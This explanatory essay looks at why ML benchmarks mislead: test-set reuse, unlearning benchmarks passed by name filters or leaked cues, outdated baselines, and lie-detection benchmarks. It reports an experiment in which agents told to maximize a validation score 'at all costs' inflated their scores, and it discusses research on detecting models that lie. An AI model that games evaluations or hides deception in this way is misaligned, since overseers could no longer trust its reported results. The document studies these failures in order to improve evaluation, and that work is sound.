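By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, often tuning on them directly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

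The pattern of gains across models doesn't fit overfitting, even though that result looks like it. If researchers had been adapting to the old photographs, later models should have gained less on the new photographs. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set came with 1.1 extra points on the new set, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 set came with 1.7 on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed.

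Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily human labellers had matched each photograph to its category. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions. Their results don't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

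Kaggle provides a cleaner test because most contests randomly split one test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part, and scores on the private part determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting.

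Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. Three of these had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 examples, one drew all its data from seven people, and one didn't split its data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

These reassuring results have several explanations. Mania and colleagues showed that the models made similar errors. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who only checks whether she has clearly beaten the previous best is in effect using the Ladder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) add in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that a test set is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

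Interpretability and safety benchmarks have fewer of these protections. MIB's private sets for circuits have 50 to 1,188 examples, and TOFU's forget sets have 40 to 400 questions. WMDP questions have four possible answers. Some metrics, such as SAEBench's, also vary with the random seed, which gives researchers another source of lucky scores.

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies also provide little evidence about flawed metrics or narrow tasks. A classifier can't easily fake the ability to label photographs correctly, and the new test photographs came from the same sources as the old ones. Unlearning benchmarks are more exposed to both problems.

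### Unlearning methods that fail on slightly different questions

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public list. Of these, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The WMDP paper had warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but at least four papers did so.

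Thaker and colleagues then changed the test questions in ways an ordinary user might. For TOFU, they put two questions in one prompt, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. A retain model answers the first wrongly and the second correctly. TOFU's preference-optimization baseline, a form of refusal training, refused both questions in one example. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts them, gave both names, including the one it was supposed to suppress.

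Over the whole test, both methods did much worse on retain-set questions when paired with a forget-set question, mostly because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent started from a lower score, which hardly changed.

One test for WMDP replaced one wrong option in each of MMLU's general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the text to be unlearned. The correct answer remained among the options, and the test left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the new option might have been right. The original model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to reject. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by 28 percentage points, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every subject.

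This likely happens because RMU disrupts the model's activations on text resembling the forget set, and a single term from such text is enough to trigger the disruption. A student asking an ordinary biology question could run into the same problem.

These results are more worrying than the drop on ImageNet, where the new photographs lowered every model's score but barely changed their ranking. Here a harmless change badly hurt some methods but not others, so it could affect which method looks best. But Thaker and colleagues tested only three methods on TOFU and two on WMDP, so it is unclear how common the failures are.

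#### High scores without unlearning

Thaker and colleagues also got nearly perfect scores on TOFU without changing the model. Every TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal when it finds a name from the forget set. It blocked every forget-set question for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% for the largest, where it missed a question that used only a surname. Accuracy on the retain set was 100%. Filters can be useful in practice, but real users don't always give full names, and this one leaves all the knowledge in the model.

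ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college" to tell retain questions from forget questions. Its developers had trained it on the test questions instead of the documents that come with the benchmark. The evaluation software begins each prompt with a line that names the topic, and "college" often appears in the topics of the retain questions but never in those of the forget questions. The classifier separated the two sets perfectly with that line but was right 37% of the time without it, which is worse than guessing. This finding applies to the first version of the ECO paper.

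Thaker and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to block forget-set questions. It did no better than chance on the questions when trained on WMDP's documents, but did well on half of the questions when trained on the other half. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which should be low in the first three columns and high in the last. The first two rows cover all the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

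| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Classifier, held-out half | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 |

The classifier roughly matches RMU on biology, does better on chemistry and worse on cybersecurity, and reduces general knowledge slightly more. Its success depends on being trained on questions in the right format, which a developer might get from real users but not from WMDP's documents.

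Some researchers even tested models on the data used to train them. Thaker and colleagues cite two papers that did this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety questions that comes with a separate test set.

Unclear goals can also lead researchers to rely on the test questions. WMDP treats virology as general knowledge to keep, even though it overlaps with the dangerous biology to be removed. RMU lowered virology accuracy from 52.4% to 25.9%, and WMDP's instructions don't make clear how much of that drop is damage and how much is successful unlearning. A developer who wants a high score has to infer from the questions what to keep and what to remove.

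### Beating only the listed baselines

When a benchmark ships with baselines, their scores also stay fixed while new methods keep arriving, so the chance that some method beats a baseline by luck grows. Suppose a baseline has a true accuracy of 90% on MIB's 50 multiple-choice questions, and 20 equally good methods come out. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them scores higher than the baseline is about 92%. That method's author could accurately report beating the baseline, and if the other 19 results went unpublished, readers couldn't tell that it was luck.

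Once a method beats every baseline in a fixed suite, its author has little reason to look for a stronger comparison, and a reviewer who trusts the suite may not ask for one. This happened with NeuMF in recommender research.

WMDP's original baselines had a similar gap, since they all change the model's weights. Nobody had to compare a new method with a filter, although many companies would try a filter first. Thaker and colleagues' classifier beat two of the bundled methods, LLMU and SCRUB, on every measure they reported, except that it did not beat SCRUB on biology. A new method that beat only the bundled methods might not beat a simple classifier.

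### Choosing a remedy

The table summarizes which remedies help with which problem.

| Problem | Private test set | Fresh questions of the same kind | Held-out tasks and models | New baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest of many entries | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tuning on the test questions | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flaw in the metric | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Can reveal it |
| Gains limited to the suite | No | No | Yes | No |
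| Weak list of comparisons | No | No | No | Yes |

The easiest way to reduce the effect of luck is to add questions. MIB's multiple-choice questions come from a simple template, so its developers could generate thousands. When questions are hard to produce, benchmark developers could retest only the leading entries on a fresh set. The first-round winner's expected score would then fall to its true accuracy, because it wasn't selected for its performance on the new questions.

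A private test set like MIB's keeps participants from tuning their methods to it, as long as they can't query it too often. But it also makes a method's errors harder to study, and someone has to run an evaluation server, as with retrieval leaderboards.

Bertran and colleagues tested another check that doesn't need a server, in which a fresh agent tries to reproduce a score from the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens. They first gave other agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in those agents' work, the score was more than 10% better on the validation set than on new data. The fresh agent failed to reproduce any of these 38 inflated scores, but it reproduced all but 6 of the other 64. A short description can convey a good method but can't hold the answers to thousands of questions.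 The test used blatant cheating, so the check may be less sensitive to milder cases.

Hidden questions don't fix a flawed metric. The name filter would do just as well on new TOFU questions, because they would contain full names too. Thaker and colleagues recommend hidden questions in formats that participants haven't seen, such as short answers alongside multiple choice. Another approach is to add the filter to the baseline suite. A nearly perfect score for a method that removes nothing shows that the metric is wrong. The random-weight control for non-linear featurizers would serve the same purpose in MIB.

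Gains that don't carry over to other tasks are the hardest to detect using the benchmark alone. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", but the less familiar tasks they chose for MIB are now public too. A stricter test would keep a whole task or model secret until researchers had submitted their code, then replace it after the results were published.

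New baselines fix only a weak list of baselines. They make old and new results harder to compare, unless the developers keep a few of the original baselines and rerun them on every new test set.

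## Outdated baselines and the upkeep of benchmark suites

A baseline can become too weak without changing. In the formal-English example, prompting scores 70 with one chatbot, prompt and judge. Two years later, people have a better chatbot and know better prompts, but the score in the benchmark's table is still 70. Retrieval researchers spent a decade beating baselines that were weaker than systems they could already download, and researchers using newer suites could end up doing the same.

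### How baselines go out of date

The most visible cause of outdated baselines is an ageing model. MIB uses GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and three models from 2024: Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues kept all four for the 2025 shared task. The models' age does MIB only limited harm, because researchers can test a method for finding circuits on any model that can do the task. But the benchmark only includes combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so weak models limit the tasks it can cover.

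The use of old models matters more in AxBench, where prompting gained far more from the larger Gemma model than steering did. Current models probably follow instructions better still, so AxBench may understate how far steering now trails prompting. The benchmark accepts any list of concepts, which makes it fairly easy to rerun prompting or DiffMean on a new model, but someone would have to train and label SAEs for that model before running the SAE baseline.

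The judge can also change or disappear. Wu and colleagues generated AxBench's examples with a dated version of GPT-4o-mini, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and also use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Naming a dated version guards against silent updates, but OpenAI decides how long that version stays available. If OpenAI withdrew it, the public examples would remain, but nobody could score a new method on exactly the same scale. The SAE scores shifted when Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reran them with a different judge and averaging method.

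Some benchmarks also fix the model that others are compared against. In the chatbot benchmark described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023. This keeps the scores comparable, but once new models win nearly every comparison, their scores will hardly differ. The best of the 72 models on the page scored 0.79, and the leading ones date from 2024.

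A baseline can become outdated even when the model and judge stay the same, if someone finds better settings or a better simple method. Gradient difference came last in OpenUnlearning's ranking, yet a carefully tuned version won the SemEval competition. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was supposed to be the upper limit in MIB, but a slightly modified version scored up to 12 points higher. A simple classifier outscored some of WMDP's original baselines. The tables in the original papers don't include these stronger results.

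The last cause is code that exists in several copies, like the differing versions of NPO that Dorna and colleagues found. A correction to one copy doesn't reach the others. The same happens when papers copy published scores. RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers that are meant to resist deliberately altered images, also has a board for ordinary image damage such as fog. Its code resized and cropped images that were already the right size. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, the maintainers fixed this in May 2022 and the top two entries swapped places, so any paper that had copied the old scores then had the wrong leader.

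*TARE* (2026) checked a leaderboard for defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model's training data. The scores on the web page matched the site's results files in 226 of 252 cells. Of the 26 mismatches, 25 came from one attack that the maintainers had rerun for the current site. *TARE* also failed to reproduce one public entry with the supplied settings, but the code version and random seed used for that entry were unknown.

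### How a copied score turns a tie into a gain

Suppose the typed instruction scores 70 on the old chatbot and 80 on a new one, and a new steering method also scores 80 on the new one. The two methods are tied. But an author who runs only her own method and copies the baseline from the benchmark's table will report a gain of 10 points:

apparent gain = (new method − baseline, both on the new model) + (baseline on the new model − baseline on the old model)

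= (80 − 80) + (80 − 70) = 0 + 10

The second term has nothing to do with her method. Adding test questions won't shrink it, and a significance test would count it as a real difference.

The same thing happens if the test changes instead of the model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates image classifiers with a shortened version of AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test. To save computing time, this version omits one of the attacks and uses 40 steps instead of 100. An easier test makes every classifier look more robust, and the scores came out about half a point above those on the leaderboard. The paper reran its baselines with the same shortened test, so its comparison was fair. Copying the baselines' scores from the leaderboard would have given its own method an unearned gain of about half a point, which is enough to move the fifth model in RobustBench's main ranking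 (70.69%) past the fourth (71.07%).

A wrong baseline figure can distort a comparison much more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers to measure how much the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered images. An incorrect figure for one ordinary classifier had made a defended model look 21.08 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. After Bunzel corrected it, only two defended models were still more accurate than their counterparts, by at most 0.40 points.

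### The cost of rerunning everything

The safe course is to rerun the baselines whenever something changes. A complete table needs one run for every pair of method and model, so the work grows with the number of methods times the number of models. For a suite with ten methods and four models:

| Change | Results to redo or add |
|---|---|
| Add a method, or fix one method's code | 4 |
| Add a model | 10 |
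| Change the metric or the judge | 40 |

If this suite gains two methods and one model every year, a full table will have 180 results after five years (20 methods × 9 models). Running each combination on several tasks, or with several tuning trials or random seeds, multiplies that number further.

Testing models that are already trained takes the least compute. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the full AutoAttack took 18 minutes on a small classifier, 39 minutes on a medium one and 90 minutes on a large one, using one A100 GPU. At 39 minutes each, testing the 98 models in RobustBench's largest ranking would take about 63 hours, which most research groups could manage.

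Methods that need training and tuning take longer to run. OpenUnlearning's comparison uses 27 trials for each of eight methods. At about 15 minutes a trial, it would take about 54 hours (8 × 27 × 0.25) for the library's smallest model and one forget set. The library also offers models three and eight times as large.

AxBench tests each steering method on 500 concepts at 14 strengths with ten instructions, which makes 70,000 answers per layer. The eight methods produce 2.24 million answers across all four layers, and the judge has to rate every one. Saving the answers would help a great deal if the judge were replaced, since the new judge could rate the old answers, but changing the steered model would mean generating them all again.

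Because of costs like these, MIB's results already have many blank cells, mostly for the larger models. An author who wants a complete comparison has to fill them in herself.

### RobustBench and the moving upper bound

RobustBench has had this problem for longer than the interpretability suites have. It tests classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to affect the correct label but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration of a permitted size.

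Nobody can try every alteration to an image, so researchers run an attack that searches for a harmful one and count the images for which it finds none. This count is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might find alterations that the first one missed. A defence can therefore look strong just because it was tested with a poor attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. The maintainers run it themselves instead of accepting the scores in a paper. One model's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.4% when the maintainers repeated one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one.

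That attack doesn't use the model's gradients, which the other three follow to find harmful alterations. If it does much better than they do, the defence has probably just made the gradients useless. AutoAttack now gives a warning when this attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the drop from the other three, and the leaderboard flags the entry.

The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack and another for the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from any attack so far. AutoAttack scores stay comparable across entries, while best-known scores can fall as attacks improve, so the two columns can rank different models first. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. In the ranking that Ecosyste.ms copied, MeanSparse has 73.10% and comes second to a model with 73.71%. This ranking seems to use the best-known column, since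 its scores for older models match that column in the RobustBench paper. If so, a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's score by about two points and moved it from first place to second.

A benchmark is unusually simple to update when its scores are upper bounds, because maintainers only have to keep the lowest valid score. Steering benchmarks are harder to update because a new judge can raise or lower any score, and there is no rule for deciding which judge is right.

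RobustBench stays reliable partly by excluding classifiers that involve randomness, have zero gradients or solve an optimization problem for each image, because no standard attack tests them reliably. An earlier site, RobustML, ran no standard attack and relied on outsiders to send in evaluations. Croce and colleagues say these didn't arrive often enough to keep the site current.

They also promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning did consistently better at a similar computational cost. They have not replaced it so far, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper from September, still calls it the standard tool. Updates to the leaderboard have slowed. Its largest ranking grew from 63 models in the RobustBench paper to the 98 that Bunzel used in July 2026, but none of the 98 is newer than 2024. In late February 2026, SourcePulse's *robustbench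 by RobustBench*, a page that tracks the project's code, put the last change 11 months earlier, around March 2025. It showed no new issues or proposed changes in the previous month, although its summary still calls the project "actively maintained". Researchers can still use the test, but they can no longer assume that the top-ranked defence is the best available.

### Who maintains the newer suites

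TOFU's original code is no longer maintained. According to OpenUnlearning's update notes, that library replaced it on 27 February 2025 and gained a leaderboard and a simpler contribution process a month later. Dorna and colleagues report that the TOFU and MUSE repositories now direct users to OpenUnlearning as the official point of maintenance. The library grew from six methods to nine in the first version of their paper and 13 in the NeurIPS version, with some contributed by outside researchers. As of mid-January 2026, the code had last been changed two weeks earlier, and users had opened four issues in the past month, according to SourcePulse's *open-unlearning by locuslab*.

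The new maintainers also changed the benchmark. They replaced TOFU's starting models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2, because users had run into poor quality and problems with how the text was split into tokens. They tested on reworded questions, since TOFU's own test reuses the training questions. They even redefined the truth ratio as

probability of the correct answer / (probability of the correct answer + probability of a wrong one)

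A high truth ratio suggests forgetting in TOFU's version, which divides the wrong answers' probability by the correct one's, but knowledge in the new version. With a single wrong answer, an old value of 0.25 becomes 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The changes are mostly sensible, but two papers can now report a "truth ratio on TOFU" with opposite meanings.

SAEBench added the sae-probes metric after publication. Chanin's audit found sae-probes more reliable than any other metric tested, so in this case the updated suite is better than the published one. Arad and colleagues kept the MIB leaderboard open after the shared task, which they reported on in November 2025. Researchers upload their circuits or featurizers, and the server queues them for scoring on private test sets, which are useful only while someone keeps the server running.

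Wu and colleagues planned to add tasks to AxBench as methods for labelling and steering improved. Much of the later work has instead appeared as separate benchmarks, such as SteerEval and SteerScope. Each has its own concepts and training data, so their baseline scores can't simply replace those in AxBench.

Most of this work falls to universities. RobustBench's founders were at Tübingen, EPFL, Princeton and Purdue, and OpenUnlearning's were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Carnegie Mellon and the company DatologyAI. The submission rules determine who does the work of evaluating each new result. The maintainers of RobustBench and MIB do the final scoring themselves. OpenUnlearning lets contributors add their own results to the leaderboard, which is less work for its maintainers but requires them to trust the reported numbers. Authors who don't want to share their model with RobustBench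 yet can run AutoAttack themselves and have the entry marked as unverified. The maintainers may remove the entry later if they never receive the model.

### Fixed versions, living versions and the link between them

Keeping a benchmark suite fixed means a higher score can't come from a change in the test, while updating it keeps the comparisons close to what people would really use. How much a suite loses by not being updated depends on the baseline. A random circuit is as good a floor control today as it was in 2025, provided the model is the same. Incumbent baselines become outdated fastest because they represent what a practitioner would do now.

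Versioned releases offer most of the benefits of both freezing a benchmark and updating it. The maintainers freeze the data, code, models, judge and settings under a version number, and authors give that number with every score. Version 2 can then change anything while version 1 stays available. Without version numbers, users have to identify their copy of the benchmark themselves, as *TARE* did by recording the download date and file checksums.

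A benchmark's version number matters even when its test data stays the same. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, which scores attacks on image classifiers by how close each comes to the best result from all the attacks tested. Adding a stronger attack improves that best result, so the older attacks' scores can fall.

To connect two versions, maintainers can run some of the same methods on both. Suppose the formal-English benchmark gets a new judge:

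| Method | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random adjustment | 20 | 30 |
| Steering method | 50 | 54 |
| Typed instruction | 70 | 70 |

All three pairs fit the line new = 0.8 × old + 14, so a method that scored 60 with the old judge would get about 62 with the new one. Three points could fall on a line by luck, so a real overlap run should include more methods of several kinds. If the steering method had gone from 50 to 72, it would have overtaken the typed instruction, and any conversion that preserved the old ranking would be wrong. In that case, the maintainers should treat the two versions as different tests.

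Suites also need a way to retire parts that no longer work. Evidence can justify retirement, as in Chanin's advice to stop using two SAEBench metrics, SCR and TPP. Retirement can also be routine, as in Android Bench, a benchmark for AI models. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that on 8 July the maintainers added eight models, archived six and moved the benchmark to a new framework. Archiving is better than deleting because older papers still refer to those scores. But overlap runs are essential when the models and the framework change on the same day, since either change could shift the scores.

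Maintainers should write retirement rules before anyone knows which methods the rules will remove, especially if one of their own methods is ranked. They might drop a baseline from the suite's default list once a method that needs less compute has beaten it on every model in two successive versions. Floor controls should be exempt because they are meant to score poorly.

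## Whether the suites changed what gets published

Suppose the formal-English benchmark is released with prompting's score of 70 built in, and 50 papers cite it within a year. Some may only list it as related work. Others may use its questions and judge but compare their method only with other steering methods. The benchmark has changed what gets published only if more papers report prompting's score, researchers drop methods that lose to prompting, or research groups move to other problems because of the benchmark.

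A citation to a benchmark suite doesn't by itself show that the suite changed what gets published. For example, *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a multilingual steering benchmark, cites AxBench and MIB to point out that neither tests steering across languages. Both suites gain a citation from this, regardless of which baselines *CLaS-Bench* itself includes.

The clearest evidence would be a count of the baselines in steering, SAE and unlearning papers from before and after 2025. Thaker and colleagues' survey of 72 unlearning papers can't show a change, because they all date from 2024. Individual papers, download figures, contests and one laboratory's change of plan provide weaker evidence.

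### New methods tested on AxBench

In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. Some later methods aim directly at that gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, used AxBench to develop and test RePS, which trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (y_c) and one without (y). With the steering vector active, training increases

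Δ = β × log p(y_c) / |y_c| − log p(y) / |y|

where p is the steered model's probability for an answer and |y| is the answer's length. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the ordinary one. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the opposite preference.

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate a new steering vector for each request. The network's inputs are the model's activations on the request and a description of the concept.

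The table compares both methods with prompting on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The 2B and 9B models are Gemma-2, and the 12B and 27B models are the newer Gemma-3. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the Gemma-3 models on 100 concepts and with longer answers.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
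| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Single vector, older objective | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | – | 0.74 | 1.09 | – | – | – |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | – | 0.61 | 0.93 | – | – | – |

RePS beats prompting only on the smallest model. With a single vector, it gets 82 to 83% of prompting's score on the 9B model at layer 20 and on both Gemma-3 models.

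HyperSteer ties with prompting on concepts from its training data. On new concepts, prompting scored 0.76 and 1.09 on the two models, and HyperSteer trailed by about 0.15 on both. The new concepts are the fairer test, since a user can write a prompt for any concept without training anything. HyperSteer also takes far more work to set up than a fixed vector, because it needs a second network, a shortened copy of the steered model that Sun and colleagues trained on about 16,000 concepts.

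Much of the progress since AxBench came from tuning an old method. The "older objective" in the table trains a method to make answers containing the concept more likely. AxBench's supervised steering vector (SSV) used this objective and averaged 0.026 over the four Gemma-2 columns. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 runs to find good settings and varied the steering strength during training, and their version averaged 0.65. RePS averaged 0.72. The best steering method in the AxBench paper, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54, so the better-tuned baseline accounts for about 60% of the improvement from ReFT-r1 to RePS.

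Both papers share authors with AxBench, so they are weak evidence that other researchers changed their habits. But some outside groups report the comparison too. Heyman and Vandeputte underline the steering results that beat prompting and also test steering and prompting together. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reuses AxBench's prompting scores for Gemma-2, after checking that its own prompts score about the same on the 9B model (1.079, against the published 1.075).

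Other papers leave prompting out. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's metric, but its discussion of the scores compares the new method only with two other steering methods. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a steering benchmark, came out more than a year after AxBench. Its comparison of how well methods control four models includes the unsteered model and four activation-based methods, but not prompting. These few examples don't show what share of steering papers now include prompting, and papers that use AxBench are probably more likely than most to do so.

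Steering's losses to prompting may also have encouraged researchers to look for tasks where steering has an advantage. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a model could keep to rules, such as avoiding a certain kind of content, when the user told it to ignore them. They scored this like AxBench, but replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c. On the 27B model, a written instruction scored 0.28 and a RePS vector scored 0.73. On the two smallest models, steering won at one of the two layers and lost at the other. Without an attack, prompting was better at suppressing concepts on all four models. The comparison with prompting therefore helped narrow the case for steering from the general claim that it controls models well to the more specific claim that it resists attacks.

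### How much researchers use the other suites

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, call SAEBench "now the standard benchmark" for SAEs and run all its default metrics, including SCR and TPP, which Chanin's audit advised researchers to drop. SAEBench clearly influenced which scores this paper reports. But SAEBench compares SAEs with each other by default, so a paper can use it without testing an SAE against a strong method of another kind.

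The results also suggest that the suite's scores don't show how much an SAE's latents depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. With 1% of the data, reconstruction was only modestly worse, and several other scores were close to those of the fully trained SAE. Yet for one design, only 2% of the latents closely matched latents in the fully trained SAE, rising to 29% with 10% of the data. The unmatched latents aren't necessarily worse, since SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds also learn different latents. But anyone relying on a particular latent would need to know about these differences.

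The OpenUnlearning paper (Dorna et al.) reports that its unlearning library had more than 250 stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks) and 20,000 model downloads. The downloads cover more than 450 models, an average of about 44 each. They include downloads by people who only needed a starting model for TOFU, so the figure doesn't show how many authors ran the baselines.

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took seven methods from the OpenUnlearning library: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and four that weren't in the library's original list of nine. Gradient difference and NPO were already common comparisons in 2024, so OpenUnlearning may have made them easier to run without changing how often authors choose them.

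A well-known method can also be a weak baseline if it is poorly tuned. Yang, Wang and colleagues needed up to seven rounds of tuning to get a good result from an unlearning method, and the best settings for one model or dataset didn't carry over to another. They propose averaging the weights of models from several runs, which often works better than any single run. This work gets better results from existing methods, which is the kind of research the Netflix Prize rewarded.

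Few teams entered the 2025 MIB shared task. Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and one team submitted two methods to the causal-variable track. The SemEval unlearning contest drew 24 teams the same year. But researchers can use MIB without entering a contest, so turnout is a poor guide to what they publish.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

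The best-documented shift in research effort came in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They had trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they had expected a probe on a few SAE latents to be more robust than an ordinary one.

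The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

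The DeepMind team built this comparison itself, so it can't be credited to a baseline suite. Smith and colleagues describe the results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cite negative results from parallel projects, including AxBench on steering and Kantamneni and colleagues on probing. The probing study wasn't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both it and the DeepMind project. One co-author of the post later added that the known defects of SAEs and the lack of convincing successes had mattered too. AxBench probably contributed to the decision to pivot, but the team might well have pivoted without it.

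Studies like this one can also become part of a suite. SAEBench's unlearning metric came from an earlier attempt by Farrell and colleagues to use SAEs for unlearning, and Smith and colleagues thought their task could be used to test future SAEs even if current ones failed it.

In the discussion below the post, Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the probing result showed. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalize better. He also thought that when an obvious method from outside interpretability wins, such as a linear probe used only as a classifier, researchers should usually lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed, not just their opinion of SAEs. One of the post's authors replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they have to help with tasks people care about, and that detecting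 harmful intent is one such task. Researchers can therefore change direction because of a baseline result and still disagree about which direction to take.

### SAE research since the negative results

Researchers have continued to develop SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent in a TopK SAE stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. For rarely active latents, the rate fell from 65% to 50% as the number of latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Their new training method raised the rate by about 9 percentage points. They cite Korznikov and colleagues' random controls among the reasons not to judge an SAE by reconstruction alone. In this case, the criticism seems to have affected how researchers evaluate SAEs.

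Jørgensen and Hansen dispute AxBench's conclusion about SAEs, but even they report how SAEs compare with prompting. Without AxBench, a paper defending SAEs might have compared them only with other steering methods.

Negative results may also have become more common because suites make them easier to produce. Someone with a scoring script and ten ready-made methods can write a paper showing that most of them lose to prompting. More such papers could appear even if the people inventing new methods didn't change how they work. AxBench and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues both reported negative findings and were accepted at a leading conference, the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. But Kantamneni and colleagues built their own baselines, so a suite isn't necessary to get negative findings published there.

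### Baselines for lie detectors

The design has also spread to lie detection. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests methods for detecting when a language model is lying. To find out what a model believes, Liars' Bench asks it the same question several times without pressure to lie. A later statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer. According to Anthropic's alignment researchers, the main finding is that detectors fail to generalize across types of lie.

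These tests depend on knowing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They trained 13 models whose written reasoning gives evidence of the hidden belief. They found that detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

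In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a contest inspired by Liars' Bench. Entrants had to beat all four of the organizers' baselines to win a share of $50,000, a much firmer rule than a default in an evaluation script. Black-box entries could read the conversation and question the model, and white-box entries could also use its activations. EleutherAI, a research group that entered, published these AUROC scores, averaged here over three model families. Iris and Notus are the two validation datasets.

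| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a language model as judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Baseline: the best white-box probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

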